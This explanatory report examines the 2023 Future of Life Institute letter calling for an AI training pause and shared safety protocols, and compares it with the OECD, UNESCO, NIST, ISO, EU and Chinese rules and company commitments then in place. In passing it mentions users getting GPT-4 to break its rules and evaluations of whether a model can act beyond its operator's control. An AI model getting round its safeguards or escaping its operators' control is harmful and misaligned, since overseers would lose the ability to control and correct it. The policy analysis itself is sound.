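# The 2023 call for shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and why none existed

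## What the March 2023 open letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The companies would use that time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. A safety protocol is a written procedure that states what a developer must test, protect and report when building or releasing a model, and when it must stop. No such shared protocol existed in March 2023.

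The institute is a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofit groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but reached the wider public about a week later. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Some early signatures were fake because the text leaked before the institute was ready to check who was signing. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's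 AI laboratory, signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody running OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### GPT-4 and what it took to build

The company OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the release as part of an increasingly heated competition among technology companies. GPT-4 is a large language model that takes in text or images and produces text. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, the company first trained the model to predict the next word in a document, using public internet data and licensed material, and then adjusted its answers using human feedback.

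A training run is a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

GPT-4 is a general-purpose AI model, a term from EU law for a model usable for many tasks that its developer did not specifically plan for. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Its performance was uneven, with a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and OpenAI warned that it still made up facts. Even so, it outperformed existing language models on most of the standard tests OpenAI ran, which made it the frontier model at the time. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or beyond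 the most capable level of its day.

Engineers measure training computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion. The group rates this estimate as low-precision. It based the figure on the likely hardware and training time because OpenAI refused to publish the model's size, hardware or compute, citing competition and safety. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

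Compute matters here because it buys improvement at a rate that developers can forecast. Loss is a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, and OpenAI fitted the losses of small models to a curve,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is compute, a and b come from the fit, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Forecasting what the model would be able to *do* was harder. OpenAI managed it fairly well for a set of programming problems. But on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models had got worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend. So a developer could know in advance roughly how good the next model would be at prediction and still be surprised by its abilities, which is what the institute had in mind when it complained of "unpredictable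 black-box models with emergent capabilities".

Few organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, including energy and the value the hardware lost while in use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a figure above $100 million, which ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* repeats from Wired without a breakdown. The two figures need not conflict, because the lower one excludes staff and earlier experiments. The cost of buying the hardware, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at $800 million, better shows how few organisations could compete. In early 2023 the contenders were Google, OpenAI, which had billions from Microsoft, and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers.

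### The pause, the protocols and the list for governments

Headlines focused on the pause, which was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the companies did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The pause would have covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Other research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market.

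Kahn noticed on the first day that the letter left "powerful" undefined and gave no method of verification. The institute's FAQ, published two days later, suggested using the amount of computation in training as a proxy for power, so that a pause might apply to training runs above some compute threshold. Epoch AI notes that the EU later adopted a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a little under half of GPT-4's estimated total. The FAQ added little on verification beyond the letter's own call to track large pools of computing power.

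The letter proposed the pause to give companies and independent experts six months to write the protocols, which were meant to stay in force after training resumed. Someone could want the protocols without supporting the pause, or accept a pause but doubt that anyone could write decent protocols in that time.

The letter closes with a separate list of measures for developers to pursue with policymakers:

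- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarking, to tell synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Some of these measures, especially the auditing system, would have supported the safety protocols. Watermarking and funding to cope with disruption from AI have little to do with them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in the FAQ that the measures would take longer than six months to put in place, and it gave some of the detail in a policy brief that April.

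### What the wording commits anyone to

In two sentences, the letter asks for "a set of shared safety protocols for advanced AI design and development". Independent outside experts would rigorously audit and oversee these protocols, and systems that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nearly every phrase adds a requirement, and several are vague.

"Shared" means that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would follow the same rules. Without common rules, a company that spends three extra months on testing loses three months to any rival that doesn't. The institute suspected that the leading laboratories would have liked a pause but felt unable to take one alone. A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, provided everyone follows it.

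The letter's phrase "design and development" means the rules would apply before release. For example, OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered those months, even though the weights already existed and someone could in principle have stolen them.

OpenAI had already partly supported this idea. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its February 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans), endorsed independent audits before release and said that "at some point" independent review before training might become important. The institute quoted the remark about review before training and replied, "That point is now." It did not quote the next sentence, which is closer to the content of a safety protocol than anything in the letter. In that sentence, OpenAI called for public standards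 on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw it from use.

"Rigorously audited" means more than testing. Red-teaming means having people try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon or act beyond its operator's control. Both produce findings, and the company decides what to do with them. A third-party audit is a check of a model or a company's practice by someone the company does not control, and it needs a written standard. OpenAI had brought in over 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and had published a system card, a developer's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, but there was no common standard for an auditor to judge the model against. An auditor would also need confidential access, because the public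 technical report leaves out almost everything about how OpenAI built the model.

The institute did not name the "independent outside experts" who would audit and oversee the protocols. It also wanted independent experts to write the protocols with the companies, and if the same people did both jobs, they would be reviewing their own work. "Overseen" is a stronger word than "audited", since an overseer can usually intervene while an auditor reports. The institute left open whether these experts could halt a training run, who would appoint them and who would pay them.

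"Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is the hardest phrase in the letter to defend. It borrows the standard of proof from criminal trials and puts the burden on the developer. In a footnote, the institute claimed ample legal precedent and cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which say that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". But that test concerns how much danger is acceptable, while reasonable doubt concerns how strong the evidence must be. Someone can be certain that a drug harms one patient in ten thousand and still think it reasonable to sell. The letter also sets a third standard, that confidence in a system's safety should grow with the size of its potential effects.

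Taken literally, the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard would probably have ruled out every large language model of the time. OpenAI admitted that users could still get GPT-4 to break its rules. The softer OECD reading is achievable, but someone still has to decide which risks count and how much of each is too much.

### Five questions for any rule

Stripped of its most ambitious phrase, the request yields five questions to put to any law, standard or company policy.

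1. Does it cover the building of general-purpose models? This comes from "design and development" and from the letter's concern with systems "human-competitive at general tasks". A strict rule on the use of AI in hiring, for example, would not count.
2. Does it fix a point at which the developer must stop? The letter sets no such point for the protocols, but a requirement to show safety is empty if failing to show it changes nothing. Companies later wrote safety frameworks, policies of their own that tie safeguards to capability levels, partly to answer this.
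3. Does it provide an outside check? The checker might be a private auditor or an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.
4. Does it bind anyone? The signatories wanted companies to "implement" the protocols and wanted governments to step in if the pause failed. A voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to keep, falls short here.
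5. Does it apply across companies and countries? "Shared" covers the companies. The countries are an inference, but a fair one: OpenAI's base is San Francisco and DeepMind's is London, so no single government could easily reach all the key actors.

*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, cites the US Federal Aviation Administration as proof that regulation can make a technology both safe and widely used. In the United States, a manufacturer needs the agency's certificate for a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the agency separately approves the factory's production system, so the rules cover both design and manufacturing. A design gets no certificate unless people can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits and the structure can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.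 The agency can also ground a type that later proves dangerous. These requirements are binding under federal law and apply to both Boeing and Airbus. The Chicago Convention of 1944 provides for minimum standards among nearly all countries.

Airliners meet the requirement for outside checks only in part, because the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Congressional investigators faulted that arrangement after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Airliners clearly meet the other four requirements, but reaching this point took decades of accidents and revisions. Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours, rather than that an aircraft be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody in 2023 could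 have calculated a comparable figure for a language model.

### The Asilomar precedent

When asked whether anything like this had happened before, the institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, that is, DNA joined together from different organisms. (The "Asilomar AI Principles" in the letter are a separate document, from a 2017 meeting at the same place in California.)

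In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, including some that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. They feared that altered microbes could escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and replaced the halt with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Containment ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside as a second barrier. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines, which laboratories had to follow to keep its grants.

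The pause, the protocol and a way of enforcing it all came within about two years. The 2023 proposal was similar, but it differed in the most important respects. Berg and his colleagues asked their own profession to stop work they did themselves, whereas the institute asked other people's companies to stop. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, and the grant-maker could set conditions. The AI companies had private money and no funder with that power, although the biology guidelines did not bind private firms either. Containing bacteria meant physically keeping them in the laboratory, but a model that a company sells to millions of users is outside the laboratory by design.

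### Reception, and what became of the pause

Altman complained in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. He had a point about the missing nuance. The FAQ comes closest to an answer by suggesting a compute threshold, which would determine which training runs should stop but not what safety work should happen meanwhile.

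Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong risks. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and others said it played up science-fiction scenarios and neglected harm that AI was already doing. Kahn reported that Emily Bender, a linguist who had co-written a 2021 paper with Gebru on the dangers of large language models, wrote on Twitter that the risks were never about "too powerful A.I." but about concentrated power, oppression and damage to the environment and to public information. Her irritation is understandable, since that paper is the first reference in the letter's footnotes. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected that the letter would feed the hype and benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain.

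The institute replied that it took discrimination, misinformation and job losses seriously, had backed several efforts against them, and saw no need to choose. This answers the charge of indifference, but it answers the worry about attention less well, because legislators and journalists can attend to only so many issues.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wrote in *Time* that the halt should be indefinite because making such systems safe might take decades. The FAQ does not respond to him. It assumes that companies could work out how to proceed more safely, and anyone who rejects that assumption will consider both the pause and the protocols inadequate.

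Others doubted that the letter would do anything. Bill Gates did not think asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" that only governments could enforce, and he didn't want them to try. The institute made a more modest case than these critics allowed, hoping that a public pause would ease the pressure on each company and that the letter would build political will. It said that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was already using the letter to press governments on AI ethics.

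Another fear was that other countries would catch up during the pause. The institute answered that the pause concerned only the very largest training runs, that six months was too short for anyone to close the gap, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control. The argument about timing is reasonable for six months but not for permanent protocols, which would slow the companies that follow them for as long as others do not. The only real answer to that problem is to get other countries to adopt the protocols too.

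No pause followed. When the six months ended in September 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said there had been plenty of talk and no new laws. By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre was writing that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4's. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the largest was Grok-3, which used about 22 times GPT-4's compute and was developed by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in the same year he signed the letter.

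## Government rules and technical standards in place by March 2023

When the letter appeared, the texts that covered building an AI model were generally voluntary, and those backed by penalties dealt mainly with products and services offered to the public. A company training a large language model could consult two sets of international principles and two new guides to risk management, but it did not have to follow any of them. The European Union had a binding AI law in draft, and China had binding rules in force for algorithms that recommend or generate content. Laws on privacy, fraud and liability applied to AI companies as to any other business, but legislators had not written them with model training in mind.

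### The OECD and UNESCO principles

The OECD's AI Principles are the oldest of these texts and the one the letter relied on. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the 36 OECD members and six partner countries, including Argentina and Romania, that signed up in May 2019. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

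Five of the OECD's principles concern "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system. Five other recommendations concern government policy, such as research funding and international cooperation. Under the safety principle, systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, so that they pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse. AI actors should also manage risk at every phase, which, read literally, includes training. But the OECD set no test for unreasonable risk, appointed nobody to judge it, and attached no penalty.

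The OECD adopted its AI principles under Article 5(b) of its founding convention, which lets it make recommendations to members, rather than Article 5(a), which lets it make decisions that bind them. The principles are therefore only in a loose sense the legal precedent that the letter's footnote claimed. Forty-two governments had agreed that AI systems should not expose people to unreasonable danger, but no court or regulator could use the principles alone to hold a company to that standard.

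The principles influenced later rules, though perhaps more in vocabulary than in conduct. The EU, the United States and others use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their laws and guidance, according to the OECD. The version in force in March 2023 had no clause recommending mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD added one when it updated the principles in May 2024.

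UNESCO's members adopted its more detailed *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states were in favour, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States, home to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had not adopted the text because it left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until July 2023.

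A UNESCO guide calls the recommendation an internationally agreed legal text, meant to ensure that any organisation, company or person developing AI does so ethically. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it, but companies have no such obligations. The recommendation asks everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle to respect human rights, protect the environment and ensure safety and security. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, says a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death, and urges governments to introduce ethical impact assessments. Most of these positions concern how people use AI, and UNESCO set no condition under which a developer should halt a training run.

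### How NIST's four functions work

In a 2020 law, the US Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical guidance, to produce a resource for managing AI risk. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, two months before the letter. The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It is voluntary, and NIST has no power to fine a company that disregards it.

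The core of the framework is a set of 72 desired outcomes, which NIST groups under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company could work through these outcomes for a new chatbot, for example.

Under "govern", the company writes its policies, trains its staff, assigns responsibilities and makes senior executives answerable for decisions about risk. It also decides how much risk management it needs based on its own risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

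Under "map", the company works out what the chatbot is for, who will use it, who else it might affect, and how likely and how serious each effect would be. It also records its risk tolerance at this stage. By the end, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

"Measure" covers testing. The company picks its metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and notes the risks it cannot measure. It evaluates the chatbot for safety, security, privacy and bias, among other things. One outcome is a demonstration that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance.

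Finally, under "manage", the company uses those results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed. It ranks the risks and plans a response to the serious ones. NIST's options are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The company also documents the remaining risk to customers and users, and prepares to switch the system off if it behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

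These steps are sensible, and a company that followed them conscientiously would know far more about its product than one that did not. The weakness is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the chatbot for frauds costing the public $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million. It expects to earn $50 million from the launch. It maps the risk, measures it as well as it can, sets a tolerance that the risk falls within, documents what remains and has an executive sign off. It could then claim to have followed all four functions. But the company has accepted a risk to other people's money rather than its own, and those people have not agreed to it and will receive none of the profit.

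NIST includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet in its definition of harm, and it recommends consulting affected communities. But it recommends this only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets each company decide by its own standard when to consult them. NIST also says regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers, so a company can follow the advice without involving anyone from outside.

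NIST had a reasonable case for leaving risk tolerance open, because it was writing for uses as different as film recommendation and cancer diagnosis, where the same error rate could not be acceptable in both. It told organisations to follow existing legal and professional limits, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own where none existed. Regulators had often already set limits for banks and makers of medical devices. Nobody had set them for general-purpose models, so developers had to set their own.

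One passage in NIST's framework comes close to what the letter asked for. NIST says that if a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because they could be catastrophic, the developer should safely stop building and deploying it until those risks are adequately controlled. This covers both development and release, unlike most of the other texts. But the developer decides whether a risk is catastrophic and when it has been sufficiently managed. The passage is also in the framework's introductory part rather than among its 72 outcomes. Moving it there would not have changed much, because NIST tells users that the outcomes are not a checklist and that they may choose among them.

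NIST acknowledged that much remained unknown. It listed the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail as one of the ways AI differs from ordinary software, and OpenAI reported a related surprise with GPT-4 soon afterwards. NIST also put off evaluating whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy. It published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the whole framework, according to a notice on its *AI RMF Core* (2023).

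### The ISO/IEC guidance

ISO and the IEC, international bodies that publish technical standards for industry, released their guidance on AI risk management, numbered 23894, in February 2023. According to its abstract, the guidance is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, and any organisation can customise it to its own context (ISO/IEC, 2023). The full document costs 155 Swiss francs.

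The guidance adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, from which NIST also took some of its definitions. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares them with criteria it has set for itself and chooses a treatment. Under ISO 31000, treatments include retaining a risk by informed decision and even increasing one to pursue an opportunity, which leaves the same gap as NIST's "accept" option.

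Technical standards can gain force indirectly, when a law refers to them or a customer requires a certificate. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and not certifiable. In March 2023, an outside auditor could have used it to ask a developer sensible questions, but could not have failed a model for being too dangerous. ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for AI management systems, followed in December 2023.

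### The draft EU AI Act and its classification by use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted obligations that companies could not waive, so it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts the risks of specific uses of AI into four levels.

Classification starts with a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities, were to be illegal. High-risk purposes included safety components in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Chatbots and deepfakes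 mainly carried a duty to tell people they were dealing with a machine or with fabricated material. Everything else was minimal risk, with no new obligations.

Software for sorting job applications, for example, would count as high-risk because hiring is on the list. The provider would have to run a risk management process, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and make the software appropriately accurate and robust. Before selling it, the provider would then carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The EU has long used the same approach for machinery and toys.

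For most of the listed uses, the provider would do the assessment itself. It would check that its quality management system complied with the law, that its technical documentation showed the system met the requirements, and that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product matched that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and enter the system in a public EU database. A substantial modification would require a new assessment. An independent testing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, would be needed mainly for some biometric identification systems and for products that already required outside testing under other laws.

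The draft provided less outside checking before sale than the term "conformity assessment" suggests, though a false declaration would have been risky. The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for banned practices and breaches of the data rules. For most other breaches, the maximum was to be €20 million or 4%. National authorities would also have been able to order a dangerous system off the market.

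The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* defends the approach as proportionate because it places burdens only on systems likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. This is hard to fault for software with a single job. An image-recognition technique can sort holiday photographs or pick suspects out of a crowd, and only the second use needs much legal attention.

### Why a model with no fixed use fitted badly

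GPT-4 can sort job applications, but it can also write poems, debug code and explain chemistry, and OpenAI did not sell it for any one of these purposes. Without a specific high-risk purpose, a general model like this would not have counted as high-risk under the Commission's draft. For its chatbot version, the draft would have required little more than telling people that they were talking to a machine.

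The heavier duties would have fallen on companies that built high-risk products on the model. If a small software company had built a hiring tool on GPT-4 and sold it under its own name, it would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document the training data and design choices. But OpenAI had made those decisions and kept them confidential. OpenAI would have had the fewest obligations, even though it was best placed to fix a fault in the model.

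Testing raises a similar difficulty, because the draft called for tests against metrics suited to the intended purpose. An assessor can check how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but there is no equivalent set of checks for a model whose customers have not yet decided how to use it. Some of the dangers that worried the letter's signatories are also not specific to any listed use. For example, a model that could help someone make a weapon could do so whether its owner markets it for education or for customer service.

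Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, tried to fix this during 2022. In May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, they discussed a French text with a new definition of general purpose AI systems. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

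The text behind that position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as question answering and translation. GPT-4 clearly qualifies. If such a system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would also have to meet certain high-risk requirements. The provider would have to cooperate with the companies building on the system as well, which addresses the problem of the small software firm.

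The Council did not specify what those requirements would be. After a consultation and an impact assessment, the Commission was to set them in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. Even if the Council's draft had become law unchanged, OpenAI could not have known in March 2023 what it would have to do. The draft also allowed a provider to avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

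Industry groups disliked the compromise. The German digital association Bitkom (2022) objected that such a central question should be settled in the legislation itself, not left to the EU's administration. That is a fair point even for someone who wants stricter rules than Bitkom did. The employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that broad regulation of general-purpose systems defied the logic of a law built around risky uses, and that the Commission's draft had not included them. It feared that Europe would lose access to such systems in high-risk fields. BusinessEurope was right about the mismatch, but this could be a reason either to leave general-purpose models alone or to regulate them on some other basis, such as their capabilities. The Council had not chosen to regulate them on another basis.

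The Council also excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems" from the law, which matters more for the letter's request. Requirements on data and documentation would have affected how a company built its product, but only as conditions for putting it on the market or into service. A developer could have trained a model of any size and studied it internally without having to do anything under the Act.

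The Council did add some outside scrutiny, with at least one EU testing facility to advise the authorities and a pool of independent experts to support enforcement. The authorities would also be able to act against any AI system that presented a risk, including one outside the high-risk category. None of this was in force in March 2023. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) explained that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin. The institutions did not reach a deal until December 2023.

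### China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

China's government had moved faster. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had issued two sets of rules with other ministries, and both were in force before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to companies that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information for people in mainland China. These companies must review their algorithms regularly, avoid designs that encourage addiction or excessive spending, and let people switch off personalised recommendations. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment, and it must register its algorithm with the regulator and submit a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. In August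 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 registered algorithms, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

China's Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the regulator's term for using algorithms to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The definition mentions question-and-answer dialogue, so it covers chatbots. The rules had applied for two months when the search company Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release.

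Providers must verify their users' identities, label synthetic material that could mislead the public, and manage the content their services produce. Some duties also apply to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. Both groups must manage their training data securely, review their algorithms periodically, and arrange a security assessment if they supply tools for generating or editing faces and voices. China had therefore already placed some obligations on upstream developers while the EU was still debating how to do so.

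The fines for breaking the recommendation rules were small. A company could receive a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refused, or if the case was serious, it faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000 at the time. Suspension was a stronger threat for deep synthesis services, because officials who found a significant information security risk could require a service to stop updating content or registering new users. Violations could also bring heavier penalties under other Chinese laws.

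Both sets of rules deal largely with controlling information. The deep synthesis provisions forbid using the technology to endanger national security, damage the country's image or spread fake news, and the security assessments reflect those priorities. The regulator did not require developers to test whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its operator's control, and it did not limit how powerful a model could be. China issued rules specifically for generative AI in July 2023.

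### The instruments against the five questions

The table covers each text as it stood when the letter appeared. "Building" means the design and training of general-purpose models, before any release.

| Instrument | Covers building? | Fixes a stopping point? | Provides an outside check? | Binds anyone? | Applies across companies and countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | 42 countries at adoption |
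| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Yes, in general terms | No, though it opposes some uses | No, but it urges impact assessments | Not companies; states must report | 193 states, without the US |
| NIST framework (January 2023) | Yes, in general terms | Only when the developer judges the risk unacceptable | Optional | No | Any organisation that chooses to use it |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (February 2023) | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | Any organisation that chooses to use it |
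| EU AI Act, Commission proposal (2021) | No | No sale of high-risk systems before assessment; no limit on training | For a minority of high-risk systems | Not yet law | Would cover every company selling in the EU |
| EU AI Act, Council text (December 2022) | Only through conditions on sale; research and development exempt | As above, with details for general-purpose systems undecided | Mostly after sale, through authorities and their experts | Not yet law | Would cover every company selling in the EU |
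| China's recommendation rules (March 2022) | No | Officials can suspend a service | Registration with the regulator; assessments largely by the company | Yes | Companies serving mainland China |
| China's deep synthesis rules (January 2023) | In part, through duties on training data | Officials can suspend a service | Registration with the regulator; assessments by the company or a specialist body | Yes | Companies serving mainland China |

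## What AI companies did on their own before April 2023

No law specified how OpenAI should test GPT-4, so the company decided for itself how much testing was enough. By then, AI companies had been making public promises about safety for about six years. Some had tried withholding a model or bringing in outside testers, each in its own way. The only text that several companies wrote together dealt mainly with how to offer a finished model to customers.

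### The Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The fifth principle in the institute's *AI Principles*, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The signatories included Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

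*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) explained the worry behind this principle, which was that the first team to make a breakthrough gains money, prestige and market power, so every team has a reason to hurry. The signatories promised not to cut corners on safety standards, but in 2017 nobody had written any for advanced AI. They also set up no way to check whether a team was cooperating. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argued that, without more openness, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and decide what they meant. OpenAI's secrecy about how it built GPT-4 later supported this objection, because it deprived outsiders of much of what they would have needed to judge whether the company had cut corners.

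OpenAI made a more specific promise in its April 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

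Companies rarely make such a promise, and it might remove a reason for two careful developers to rush. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the conditions were met. If Google had announced in 2023 that it was two years from general intelligence, OpenAI could have put Google's odds of success at 40%, or decided that Google's values were wrong, and kept competing without breaking its word. The promise also doesn't apply when the rival is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocating safety would not be enough.

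In February 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give it the right incentives. According to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), by April 2026 the company had published new principles that did not mention stepping aside, although it left the old charter on its website.

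### GPT-2 and the question of what to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million weights, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and worked with university researchers who studied how convincing the model's text was and how easily software could detect it. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

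Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention, and the model does look harmless now. Releasing a model in steps and watching what happens at each one was still a good idea, but OpenAI controlled only its own copy. In August 2019, two graduate students from Brown University published a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI also had not decided in advance what evidence would make it withhold the full version permanently. The staged release dealt only with publication, and it began after OpenAI had trained the model.

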